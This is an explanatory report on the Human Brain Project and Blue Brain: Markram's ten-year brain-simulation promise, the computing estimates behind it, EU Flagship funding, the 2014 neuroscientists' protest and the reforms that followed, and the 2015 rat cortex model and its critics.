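An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. The first two figures follow from the peak speed of the 2005 machine, though Markram did not give them. They differ because the talk was based on one processor per neuron, while the 2006 estimate implies about ten neurons per processor. Reducing the requirement to a single exaflop would mostly take more efficient software.

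Markram thought the first exascale machine would use about 20 megawatts, a million times as much power as a brain. His article gave 2020 as its expected arrival date. By the end of 2014, most potential suppliers expected such machines in about 2021–22, according to insideHPC's *How the Human Brain Project will Push Supercomputing* (2014). The Human Brain Project planned an intermediate computer of some 50 petaflops, a twentieth of an exaflop, for 2016–18.

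Besides speed, the computer needs enough memory to hold the state of every synapse. Even at 100 bytes each, 10^14 synapses take up 10 petabytes (10^16 bytes). TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* listed much larger memories among the things that future exascale machines were unlikely to provide without extra research.

### From 10,000 neurons to 86 billion

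In 2009 Blue Brain's model was a column of 10,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, which is 8.6 million times as many. To reach that size in the promised ten years, the model would have had to double 23 times, or about once every five months.

Computer hardware has traditionally doubled in performance every 18 to 24 months, which gives five to seven doublings in a decade, or a 30- to 100-fold improvement. Hardware progress alone would have expanded the 2009 column to a model of at most a million neurons by 2019, about a seventieth of a mouse brain. Reaching the size of a human brain required a further 85,000- to 270,000-fold increase from other sources.

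Most of the increase in speed would have had to come from building bigger computers. An exascale machine is about 45,000 times as fast as Blue Brain's first computer, and reaching that speed would require several hundred times as much hardware on top of a decade's progress in chips. There was some precedent for this growth, since Blue Brain's machine filled four racks and by 2012 the latest Blue Gene filled 72. But larger machines cost more and use more electricity, so this kind of growth can't continue for long.

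Even an exascale computer falls short of the 8.6 million by a factor of about 190. Spare capacity might provide a factor of ten, since the first machine could hold 100,000 detailed neurons if pushed, but better software would have to provide the remaining factor of 19. Markram had hoped in 2006 that more efficient programs would save a factor of 100 to 1,000, and that specialised chips would add at least as much again. He concluded that simulating a human brain could be possible in principle "even with current technology". The computing plan was optimistic but not absurd if one accepts those hopes and assumes that somebody would build the exascale machine on time and let the project use it.

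The other way to close the gap was to simplify the neurons. That would have gained a factor of a thousand on the same machine, but Markram had ruled it out.

These calculations leave out the speed of the simulation. Around the time of the talk, the column ran about a hundred times slower than real tissue, so one second of activity took more than a minute and a half to simulate. Markram thought better software could bring it close to real time, but the calculations already count those gains towards the larger model. Without further gains, computing power would have to double nearly seven more times for a simulated human brain to run in real time.

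## How did the promise become a billion-euro European project?

Markram's plan needed far more money than a Swiss laboratory could expect. In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing to spend on that scale. It proposed the Flagship programmes in April. An advisory group backed the idea in July, the month of Markram's TED talk, and ministers from the member states endorsed it in December.

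### The Flagship competition

The contest opened in July 2010, according to the European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014). The Commission invited proposals for pilot projects that would each spend a year drawing up a complete plan for a Flagship. It received 21 eligible proposals and chose six. The six teams published draft plans in May 2012, and in July the Commission opened a second round to pick two winners.

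The Human Brain Project competed with proposals on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), robot companions, sensors that use almost no power, medicine tailored to the individual, and ways to understand and manage social systems. A panel of scientists, industrialists and policy advisers judged the proposals on their scientific and technical excellence, how well the teams would carry them out, and their value to Europe's science, economy and society.

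*Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014) adds another criterion, the size of the scientific community involved. Frégnac and Laurent are neuroscientists who joined the project and later criticised it. They recall that preparation took several months at EPFL, with Commission funding, and that the plan initially included more than 240 laboratories. Many neuroscientists had doubts but signed up anyway, even when they disagreed with "certain promises used to sell it", because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again. So the long list of laboratories was poor evidence that experts believed in the goal, though an evaluator could easily have taken it as a sign that they did.

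In January 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project and a graphene project. *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (Abbott, 2013) reported that the evaluators considered these two the most likely of the six to achieve the "paradigm-shifting advances they claim". Both programmes started that October. The Human Brain Project had 112 partner organisations in 24 countries.

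The Commission wanted Flagships to run for about ten years, so every team had to say what it could do in that time. Markram had already given himself ten years in 2009, and the contest moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023.

### Why an information-technology budget paid for it

The money came from Future and Emerging Technologies, an EU scheme that supported long-term research in information and communications technology. Neelie Kroes, the Commission's vice-president for the Digital Agenda, announced the winners. To qualify, teams had to propose ways of meeting society's needs with information technology, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Human brain and graphene win FET*. A plan only to find out how the brain works would therefore not have qualified.

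Markram's plan suited this budget well because it needed supercomputers and promised new kinds of chips and robots. According to the CORDIS summary of the first grant, modern information technology had brought an understanding of the brain "within sight".

*How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021) dates the turn towards computing to the final stage of the contest and attributes it to Markram and Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who helped to found European research on brain-inspired chips. But the October 2010 proposal already included an exascale computer and robots, so the late change was probably one of emphasis. In 2011 Markram told *Science* that his team was "building a facility to build brain models" and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. He compared the facility to a telescope or a hospital scanner. Even so, he continued to publicly forecast a simulated human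 brain.

The 2023 deadline appeared in the media and also in an official paper from the Commission, which was funding the project. The paper, from September 2014, described the project's aim as "building a realistic computer model of the brain by 2023". Its milestones included a high-fidelity model of the whole mouse brain in 2021 and one of the human brain in 2023.

The choice of budget also changed the position of neuroscience. The same EU scheme had previously funded projects that combined computing and brain research, paying each up to €12 million over four years. According to Frégnac and Laurent, those projects had split their money evenly between computer science, electronics and neuroscience. The Flagship was many times larger, and its contract was for computing infrastructure. In 2014, many neuroscientists who had joined believing it was a brain research programme felt cheated because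 the managers put the infrastructure first.

### Who was supposed to pay

The European Commission's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013) announced that the winners were "set to receive one billion euros each". When the Human Brain Project started, Swissinfo estimated its total budget at €1.2 billion. The Commission planned to pay about half.

The Commission's half was for the "core project", the central consortium led from EPFL. Frégnac and Laurent put the core at about €430 million. If that figure excludes the €54 million for the first phase, the total is €484 million, close to the half a billion the Commission usually mentioned.

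The other half was to come from "partnering projects". A laboratory would first have to win a grant from a national or regional agency or a private funder, then apply to the Human Brain Project, whose core consortium would decide whether to admit it. Frégnac and Laurent expected that applicants would also have to promise their data. In 2014 they called this half of the budget "entirely hypothetical".

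The Commission had some reason to be more hopeful. Funding agencies from more than 20 countries had joined a network to support the two Flagships and were about to issue a joint call for projects. But the agencies had not committed anything like €500 million, and some of what they did pay for might have been relabelled research that they would have funded anyway.

Even the core money was uncertain. EU budget rules did not allow the Commission to commit ten years of funding at once. It provided €54 million for the first 30 months, and after that the consortium had to submit a new proposal about every two years. The amount of each new grant would depend on the quality of the proposal, the project's performance and the money available.

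### What the project received

Published sources disagree on how much of the Human Brain Project's funding came from the EU. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of an August 2023 article from *Nature*, gives a total of €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Pipa and colleagues, in their assessment for the Commission, describe the whole €607 million as EU funding.

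The individual EU grants support *Nature*:

| Period or purpose | EU grant |
|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | €54 million |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | €88 million |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | €150 million |
| Supercomputing and data storage, awarded in January 2018 | €25 million |
| **Total** | **€406 million** |

Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission* reported the second of these grants when EPFL and the Commission signed the agreement. The last grant was half of a €50 million award, and the other half came from outside the EU budget. Pipa and colleagues most likely labelled the total from all sources as EU money. The EU contributed about €406 million.

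That leaves €201 million from other sources, about 40 per cent of the half of the budget that the Commission had hoped they would provide. The EU provided about 80 per cent of its own half. So roughly three-quarters of the gap between €607 million and €1 billion was money that nobody had firmly promised.

The shortfall is a weak excuse for missing the goal, because the core got most of what the Commission had planned for it.

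### Three people in charge

Markram, Meier and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak at first ran the project as a three-member executive committee. Two of them were on the faculty of EPFL, the coordinating institution. Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given "one academic institution and three principal investigators" nearly all the power to design and manage such a large public project. Europe usually leaves science on this scale to bodies with long experience of running it, such as the European Space Agency or the particle physics laboratory CERN.

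The committee's influence extended beyond how the EU's money was spent. The core consortium was to propose the terms on which outside projects could join and choose among the applicants, though the Commission and the participating countries had to approve the terms. A laboratory with its own grant could therefore still need the consortium's consent to join.

The Flagship format did not require such concentrated control. The graphene Flagship put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board, and Frégnac and Laurent noted that the project had caused little controversy. Graphene was also a less divisive subject, so the board's membership doesn't fully explain why there was so little controversy.

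Outside supervision was slow to arrive. In September 2014, nearly a year after the project started, the European Commission was still setting up the boards that it and the participating countries would use to oversee the Flagships, and the funders' board existed only in provisional form. The three-member committee lasted until early 2015, when the project replaced it after the protest.

### Did the contest reward over-promising?

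In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Frégnac argues that the prize of up to a billion euros made the competition so extreme that teams promised too much.

Teams had an incentive to promise a lot, because the Commission asked for "visionary" programmes with "transformational impacts". A team that offered better databases and a good brain atlas would have been competing against robot companions. But the results only partly support O'Leary. Four teams with very ambitious goals lost, so an extreme goal was not enough to win. Graphene won with a less extreme goal than Markram's. It planned to move an existing material from the laboratory into industry, which was ambitious but much closer to what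 its researchers could already do. It is impossible to know from a single contest whether brain research could have won with a modest goal.

Markram made his ten-year claim a year before the call, so the call can't have prompted it, although the Commission had announced its general plans by then. His consortium left the date out of its 2010 proposal, but he went back to giving dates in 2011 and 2012, while the contest was under way. The competition probably did more to make the promise hard to withdraw than to create it. A finalist who said publicly that simulating the human brain would take several decades would have given five rivals an argument to use against him.

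*Narrators of Neuromyth* (Koksma, 2014) examines how Markram told the story, using a handful of his articles and *Bluebrain*, a series of films that the director Noah Hutton had been making about the project since 2009. Koksma, who trained as a neuroscientist, uses "neuromyth" to mean a story that claims to reveal some ultimate truth about human nature and that scientists and the public tell together. People in education use the word for a popular misunderstanding of brain research.

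Koksma thought the ten-year period was well chosen because it is short enough to create urgency and long enough that almost anything might happen. He was more worried about the milestones, because their key words were vague. In one film Markram said he thought "we will understand the brain before we finish building it", but he did not explain how anyone would recognise that understanding. The chart published in 2012 partly addressed this complaint by giving a number of neurons for each date, but it included no test of what those neurons should be able to do.

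The films also weaken Markram's later defence that he had only been offering a vision. In the first film he repeated the ten-year timeline and added, "It's going to be built," a much firmer statement than the "can" of his TED talk. He also expected to finish both the mouse and the rat brain within two or three years.

Koksma wrote that scientists in general, not only Markram, have to sell their work this way to get published and funded, and that neuroscientists routinely open papers on basic research with figures about disease. He also expected the project to improve collaboration between laboratories. His study can't show that the story won the money, because he analysed Markram's public statements and had no evidence about how the evaluators reached their decision.

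### The case for an ambitious deadline

Markram defended his timetable by arguing that a demanding one makes scientists work out what they need. Frégnac partly agrees. A fixed period gives researchers a common end point, and they can hope that new technology will arrive along the way and let them revise the plan. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, works in ten-year phases and changes its focus after finishing each phase's products, such as brain atlases.

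However, the Allen Institute chose products it could finish. A deadline disciplines people only if missing it has consequences, and Frégnac doubts that it does in a project like this one. If ten years proves too short, the founders can blame a lack of money or poor cooperation between the partners, and the funder may have spent too much to stop. He concludes that such a project is "doomed to succeed" whatever it produces, and reports that some Commission officials who oversaw the Flagship agreed.

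Another defence is that a bold goal brings new money into a field. The money for this one came from a technology budget, and the Commission pointed out in 2014 that brain researchers could still apply to its other programmes. Frégnac and Laurent thought that the impression of a huge European investment had also spurred the United States and China to start brain projects. President Obama announced the American one in April 2013, less than three months after the Flagship decision. That left very little time to plan a national programme in response to the award, though the European contest had been public since 2010.

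In Europe the gain is less clear. Many neuroscientists had feared from the start that the Flagship would take money from basic research. By 2021 Frégnac believed that it had "swallowed" most of the EU-level funding for brain science, and he did not expect the EU to renew that funding after the project ended. He gave no budget figures for how much of the money neuroscientists would otherwise have received.

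## Why did neuroscientists protest in 2014, and what changed?

The protest began over the plan for the Human Brain Project's second phase. The first grant ran only until March 2016, so preparations for the next one started in January 2014, three months after the launch. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported that the three-member executive committee decided at the end of May to cut several parts of the project from the second phase. One was the cognitive neuroscience subproject, which studied how the brain makes decisions and controls emotion. Its leader, the Paris neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He said there had been "no need to rewrite the project only months after it came into existence".

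Eighteen laboratories left the core project along with the subproject. The protesters wrote of their "deletion", while Frégnac and Laurent said that the 18 lead scientists had resigned. Markram told BBC News that the project had "repositioned" the cognitive scientists outside its core. Outside the core there were only the partnering projects, so a laboratory would have had to find its own money to rejoin.

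The plan also ended research on non-human primates and limited most experiments to human brain imaging and atlases. Frégnac and Laurent objected that an atlas records where cells and connections are without testing what they do. Under this plan, the project would still have built models of the brain but run far fewer experiments to check them against.

### The open letter

Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, one of the "repositioned" scientists, and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva wrote the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which the protesters sent on 7 July.

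The protesting neuroscientists wrote that many laboratories had refused to join the Human Brain Project at the start because its approach was too narrow, that others had left since, and that the new plan narrowed it further. They expected a review to find "substantial failures", especially in the quality of governance and the consortium's flexibility and openness.

The Commission was already due to review the project before renewing its funding. The signatories set out conditions for that review, which orso castano (2014), in *Human European Brain Project*, a blog post, reproduced in full. They wanted a panel that would:

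- consist of respected scientists with a range of approaches, none of whom had helped to develop, promote or run the project;
- publish its members' names, its procedures and its findings;
- make binding recommendations on whether the project and each of its parts should continue, and on how to divide the money;
- set up a way of choosing partnering projects that was independent of the core's administrators;
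- leave at least one member behind on an external steering committee.

If the Commission couldn't arrange this, the signatories wanted it to spend the money on neuroscience more broadly, for example through the European Research Council, which funds proposals from individual scientists. If it did neither, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues to do the same.

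The boycott pledge was a serious threat because half of the budget was meant to come from partnering projects, which needed scientists willing to apply. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could also leave the project's planned databases empty.

The letter had 154 signatures when the Commission received it on Monday, 7 July. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* reported 379 signatures by Tuesday afternoon, and Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported 517 on Thursday. The total reached about 750 by early September, and by October 2015 it was over 800, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*.

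Markram replied that the project had to work for Europe's 10,000 neuroscientists, not just 400. Even 800 signatures would be only 8 per cent of that number, and some of the signatories were students or worked in the United States. But neuroscientists who didn't sign the protest didn't necessarily support the project, and the early signatories were influential. They included directors of leading research institutes and Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October. Some, such as Peter Dayan of University College London, were computational neuroscientists, so a general distrust of computer models doesn't explain the protest.

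### Bad management or a premature goal?

Critics said the project's leaders ran it badly and had pushed neuroscience aside. They also said nobody yet knew enough about the brain to simulate a human one.

The letter is almost entirely about management and the narrowing of the programme. It never uses the word "simulation" or names Markram. It comes closest to the scientific complaint when it warns that the narrow approach created "a significant risk that it would fail to meet its goals". But it describes the original goals as understanding brain function and its effect on society, which is different from building a brain. The summary on the protest's website, copied in time.graphics' *Critical Letter of HBP Scientists* (2020), more bluntly called the project "not a well conceived or implemented project", but didn't mention simulation either.

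In interviews, opponents objected on scientific grounds. Science|Business reported that they considered a human brain simulation premature, as Dayan did, and thought results were decades away. Charles Capaday, a professor of biomedical engineering in Denmark, said the project had "more to do with science fiction than science".

A neuroscientist could therefore have signed the letter while believing that a human brain could be simulated, or thought the goal absurd but seen no point in signing. The 800 signatures are good evidence that the project had lost the confidence of a large part of its field, but much weaker evidence of how many neuroscientists thought Markram's deadline was impossible.

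### The scientific case against the simulation

Frégnac and Laurent, the latter a signatory of the letter, made the scientific argument in *Nature* on 4 September 2014. They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless measurements constrain it and it tests precise hypotheses, and that the project was short of both. There was no detailed connectome to guide the wiring, and no common format for combining data that laboratories had collected under different conditions. Above all, nobody had stated a biological hypothesis for the simulation to test. Without a programme of experiments, they wrote, the project was turning into "an expensive database-management project with a hunt for new computing architectures".

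Markram's answer on the connectome was to predict the wiring from sparse data and rules, but the Blue Brain team didn't publish its full account of the method until October 2015. In 2014, neither the critics nor the Commission had a comprehensive, peer-reviewed description of the approach the project was supposed to scale up.

A connectome would not have been enough anyway. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers finished mapping its nervous system in 1986, as an article in Nautilus pointed out, but in 2015 Christof Koch of the Allen Institute said that neuroscientists still had no complete model of the animal.

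The lack of hypotheses is the more serious problem, because modellers need a hypothesis to decide what to include. Someone studying a drug that acts on the brain's chemical messengers may have to simulate molecules, while someone studying how networks of neurons produce thought can probably start with whole cells. Nautilus compared this with weather forecasting, in which meteorologists can use physics to justify simulating pressure and temperature instead of every atom in the air. Neuroscience has no theory that would justify a similar shortcut, which is why Edvard Moser said that anyone simulating a brain "has to start with some hypothesis about how it works".

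Blue Brain tried to get round this by including as much biological detail as it could. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, objected that a model should simplify to reveal general principles. Nobody can collect all the data for a complete copy, she argued, so the modellers would have to make up many of the details, and the result would be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

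This objection goes too far if it is applied to all detailed models. Blue Brain's successful prediction about calcium showed that a model can be wrong in many details and still be useful for a particular question. The objection is much stronger against a simulation of the whole human brain, because the project had not said what such a simulation would have to get right or what result would show that it had failed.

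### The project's reply

In its official response, quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project said that its members were "saddened" and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion. It added that it was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthwhile research at every stage. Its purpose was to build technologies that everyone, including the signatories, would find useful. In practice this meant building the platforms first and leaving most work on cognition to partners or a later stage.

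That order makes some sense, since researchers with very different theories can use the same database. But the builders still have to know what the users need, and the committee was removing many of the likely users. The project later accepted this, saying in slides prepared for its funders that infrastructure had to follow the requirements of research, "or else there will be no users" (Human Brain Project, 2015).

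Markram told Science|Business that the signatories had "some valid concerns" and that the project needed to communicate better. But he told Scientific American that the project was being torn apart by scientists who "just want money for their next experiment". He also told the BBC that Mainen was largely responsible for the letter and that the project would no longer take it seriously. Six leading neuroscientists then expressed "dismay" at the project's public response, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Renewed criticism for Human Brain Project*.

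The signatories had a financial interest, because they wanted the money moved to grants they could apply for, but Markram and his colleagues also had an interest in keeping it. Dehaene, who had led the subproject that the committee cut, did not sign the letter, and some of the institute directors who signed it had no connection with the project.

In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) admits that critics don't usually offer easy solutions, but he and Laurent had offered three options in 2014. The project could drop neuroscience and change its name, split into a technology project and a neuroscience project, or restore its experimental neuroscience under new management. They thought the third option would be the hardest, and it is roughly what the project tried to do.

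### Was it like the Human Genome Project or CERN?

Markram defended the project by comparing it with the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. He said that biologists had opposed that project too, because they were afraid it would take money from other experiments, and that molecular biologists had since become "the best funded scientists in the world".

That is a reasonable answer to scientists who were worried about their grants, but it is weak evidence that the brain project would work, because bad projects attract critics too. The genome project also had a well-defined end, and a brain simulation had no comparable one. Biologists already knew how DNA stores information, and the job was to read about three billion pairs of letters. This required better machines and a lot of laboratory work, but no new theory of genetics.

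Richard Frackowiak, one of the executive committee's three members, called the project "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent replied that CERN is a cooperative organisation built around shared instruments, which physicists use to collect data and test hypotheses. Building an accelerator is extremely difficult, but engineers can do it with known physics.

The comparison works fairly well for the project's supercomputers and databases, which many laboratories could share, but badly for the simulation. A particle detector records what nature does, so its data can show that a theory is wrong. A simulation only works out the consequences of what its builders put into it, so somebody still has to do experiments to find out whether the builders were right.

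The American BRAIN Initiative is a more useful comparison. According to Scientific American, neuroscientists were similarly sceptical of it in 2013 and also feared that it would take money from other research. Officials put the initiative on hold, appointed 15 experts and spent a year developing the plan, with public workshops. In the resulting programme, many teams competed for grants to invent better tools for measuring and stimulating the brain. That goal was easier to defend than Markram's, so consultation was not the only difference. Still, the American case weakens his claim that every big science project has a rebellion, because the Americans dealt with most of theirs before they settled the plan.

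### The mediation

The Commission initially waited. Robert Madelin, who was responsible for its digital agenda, wrote on 18 July that the project's exact scope was "a matter for the project itself" and that independent experts were already evaluating the plan. In September those experts recommended bringing neuroscience back, Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) reported.

That autumn the project's board of directors set up a mediation. Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, chaired a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. They published a 53-page report in March 2015, and all but two of them supported it. (Pipa and colleagues date the report to March 2014, four months before the open letter, which must be a misprint.)

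The mediators agreed with the critics about the management. According to their report, as quoted by the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Markram belonged to every body that made decisions or carried them out, and he appointed members of the management team. He also sat on all the advisory boards he reported to. He and several other directors had benefited from their own funding decisions. In July 2014 he had called accusations that the project lacked transparency "entirely groundless".

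The committee went further than the open letter in criticizing the science. It called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain", as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). It also doubted the promised medical benefits, but it supported developing shared data and software.

Pipa and colleagues list the committee's six main scientific recommendations. The project should:

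1. set concrete long-term objectives that it could achieve in the time available;
2. concentrate on a smaller number of activities;
3. develop several complementary models at different scales, together with the computing platforms to run them;
4. bring back cognitive neuroscience and systems neuroscience, which studies how groups of neurons work together;
5. reserve part of the budget for open calls to researchers outside the project;
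6. state its mission and objectives clearly and faithfully.

According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the mediators also wanted the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems.

These recommendations are in tension, since the project had to do fewer things while taking back a whole field of research. It also had less money than planned. According to Research Professional News, the mediators found that EU funding was shrinking and that national agencies were reluctant to pay for partnering projects.

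Some of the critics, including Dayan, sat on the committee, so its agreement with them is not fully independent. But a separate panel working for the Commission reached similar conclusions that month. The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* quotes the panel's advice that decisions should be "simple, fair, and transparent" and that the project should "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". The project later described this in its slides as a "positive review". The Commission did not publish the reviewers' names, although the open letter had asked for this.

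### What the project adopted

The leadership changed before the mediators' report came out. On 26 February 2015 the board of directors voted to disband the three-member executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). A 22-member governing board took over. Christoph Ebell, the project's new executive director, told Scientific American that by the autumn Markram had stopped attending the project's internal meetings and was sending a representative.

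The project accepted the mediation report in full. It set up a working group with directors from CERN, the European Space Agency and similar organisations to design a new management structure. It also reinstated cognitive neuroscience and opened €8.9 million, a tenth of its next EU grant, to outside competition. It chose four projects in September 2015. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

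To narrow its scope, the project chose four brain functions to study first: memory, the sleep–wake cycle, visual processing and consciousness. Consciousness was an odd choice, because the project was trying to avoid unrealistic expectations. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* reported that the Commission signed an agreement on 30 October 2015 to continue the funding, so the protesters did not get the money moved to other neuroscience grants.

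Pipa and colleagues concluded that the consortium "responded in full" to the mediators. That is mostly fair for the management and for cognitive neuroscience, but too generous on communication. In September 2015, six months after the report, the slides for funders still listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things the project would develop, with no species or date given.

The effect of the boycott is hard to measure. By then the project had only about half a dozen partnering projects, but national agencies had their own reasons to hold back. Several neuroscientists from the first phase decided to stay out of the next one and see how it went. Frégnac said in November 2015 that he and others were "still sceptical". In *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015), Mainen told Science|Business that he thought the reforms went in the right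 direction but might not go far enough.

Arguments over management continued under the new structure. In August 2018 Ebell resigned after a change of leadership at EPFL and "differences of opinion on governance and on strategic orientations", according to the joint statement quoted in BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018).

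## How far did the simulations get?

While the Human Brain Project reorganised its management, the Blue Brain team went on modelling rodent brain tissue. Its milestones include maps, models and simulations, which are easy to confuse. A map records or estimates where the cells are and sometimes how they connect. A model specifies every cell and synapse in software. A simulation runs the model, and only then can researchers see whether it behaves like real tissue.

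Blue Brain built its first column in 2006 from simplified neurons. In November 2007 it completed and ran a 10,000-neuron version based on the laboratory's rat recordings. Markram told Mackenzie that by then the team's software could automatically reproduce the electrical behaviour of any recorded neuron, and that many other modellers had since adopted it. By early 2012 the team had also run its 100 connected columns, but outsiders couldn't judge how closely these models matched a rat's cortex because the team hadn't published a full account.

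### The 2015 model of rat cortex

In October 2015, Blue Brain finally described its model in full. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) presented it as a first step towards simulating the brain. The team built and ran 42 versions of the model, seven from averaged data and seven from data on each of five rats.

The model's best result concerned the effect of calcium on how neurons fire. Laboratories usually keep slices of brain in a fluid with about twice as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain. At that level (2 millimoles per litre), the model's neurons fired together in slow bursts. When Markram and colleagues lowered the calcium to 1 millimole per litre, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly, at different times. The team then recorded from real slices at high and low calcium, using a grid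 of 60 electrodes, and saw the same change.

Calcium helps synapses release their chemicals, and excitatory synapses depend on it more than inhibitory ones. In the model, lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimoles per litre shifted the balance towards inhibition by a factor of about 3.5. Below a threshold calcium level, inhibition was strong enough to stop the bursts from spreading.

This was a real prediction, since the simulation came before the measurement, but not a very surprising one. Researchers already knew that calcium affects synapses, and theorists had shown with far simpler networks that changing the balance of excitation and inhibition can switch a network between these two states. The detailed model added an estimate of the calcium level at which the switch happens, between 1.23 and 1.31 millimoles depending on which rat's data the team used.

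Markram and colleagues also tested the model against four published findings about living brains. They kept the properties of the cells and synapses fixed throughout, which they called a "zero tweak" strategy.

- In anaesthetised adult rats, moving one whisker makes some neurons fire more, some less and some no differently. The team imitated this with a single pulse in 60 fibres from the thalamus. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally led, as in the rats, but fewer cells reduced their firing.
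- Neurons in living cortex often fire independently of one another even though they share many inputs. One theory was that inhibition rises and falls with excitation and cancels it out. This happened in the model, and its neurons fired when the two got out of balance for less than 10 milliseconds.
- Soon after a burst of activity begins in a rat's cortex, trios of neurons in the fifth layer tend to fire in a precisely timed sequence. The same kind of sequence appeared in the model.
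- Some neurons, nicknamed choristers, fire in step with the cells around them, while soloists do not. The model had both, with somewhat too many choristers. Its soloists were mostly inhibitory cells and its choristers mostly pyramidal cells.

These are respectable results for a model assembled from measurements of separate cells and synapses. But the team ran all four tests close to the calcium level where the network switches, about 1.25 millimoles per litre, and reported that the effects appeared only there. It cited published measurements of 0.9 to 1.1 millimoles per litre in a living brain, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 during the transition to sleep. At 1 millimole per litre, the timed sequences disappeared. The team didn't adjust the model separately for each test, but it had some freedom to choose conditions under which the model would pass.

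The agreement was also qualitative, as Markram and colleagues acknowledged, and incomplete. For example, living cortex can alternate between sustained active and quiet states, but the model did not. The team suspected that this alternation needs the thalamus, other parts of the cortex or chemical signals that the model left out.

The team then used the model for experiments that nobody could do on an animal. In one, they enlarged the circuit step by step and found that its behaviour stopped changing at about the size of the original block. Markram and colleagues took this as evidence that a block of that size is the smallest functional unit of the neocortex, which would help settle the old argument about columns. The evidence is weak because they had chosen the block's size by how far the dendrites reach, and the result may simply reflect that same distance.

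### Did the detail matter?

Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute raised a more basic problem in a commentary in *Cell*, which Bownds (2015) quotes at length in *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* They proposed a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In their version, a trained observer tries to tell recordings of real tissue from those of a simulation. By this test, modellers should add a mechanism only if the observer could detect its effect on a specific set of measurements.

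Blue Brain's equations treat the current through thousands of ion channels as a smooth total, though each channel is a separate molecule that opens and closes at random. Koch and Buice argued that if the simulated firing still looks real, the individual molecules "would appear to be irrelevant to explain electrical activity". The same test could show that other details are unnecessary too, and they asked whether anyone would notice if the dendrites of the large pyramidal cells lost their active channels. Markram and colleagues had claimed to identify the minimum data needed to model cortex, but Koch and Buice found no rigorous argument in the papers for the chosen level of detail.

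The model's successes strengthen this objection. Its data came from the hind-limb area of two-week-old rats, while many of the findings it reproduced came from other areas of adult animals, sometimes of other species. Markram and colleagues concluded that the findings must arise from fundamental properties of cortical circuits. They may be right, but then many of the details they measured in young rats can't have made much difference to the findings.

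None of this shows that the detail was useless. Testing that would require simplifying the neurons and checking whether the results stayed the same. The 2015 team silenced whole layers and types of cell to see what they contributed, but it did not report replacing its neurons with simpler ones. In 2020 Markram told Mackenzie about Neuron_Reduce, a tool the project had developed with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to simplify detailed neurons. He said it faithfully preserves the relation between a cell's inputs and outputs, which suggests that much of the detail in a single cell can be removed when studying firing.

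Other critics thought the model did too little for its size. Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, said in Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* that the model's complexity "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured". Eliasmith had a rival approach to defend: in 2012 his group had published Spaun, a model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons that could recognise handwritten digits and draw its answers with a simulated arm. His team designed Spaun's circuits to do those tasks, which is what Markram objected to in simple models, but Spaun did produce behaviour that could be tested, unlike the simulated block of rat cortex.

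The 2015 model, the first to be published, also needed far more computation per neuron than Markram's 2012 forecast allowed for. He told Scientific American that it ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds, or 40 trillion a second, and that a human brain would need a billion times more. If each calculation is a single computer operation, that is 40,000 exaflops, whereas in 2012 he had said that a human brain would need roughly one. Scaling up by the number of neurons instead gives about 110 exaflops. Speed accounts for part of the gap, since he had never promised that an exascale machine would run a human brain in real time.

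### Towards a mouse brain

Blue Brain next turned to the mouse, and in 2018 it released a cell atlas giving the estimated types, numbers and positions of the neurons and glia throughout the mouse brain. The atlas did not include the connections between cells, so it could not be run as a simulation.

The team then predicted the wiring of the neocortex. Other laboratories had injected tracers into mouse brains to find out which areas send fibres to which, but the data were sparse. The team derived rules from these data and used them to predict 88 billion synapses among about 11 million neurons, or 8,000 for each neuron. It also developed a mathematical method of growing neuron shapes to fill such a large model, because nobody could trace enough real neurons under a microscope.

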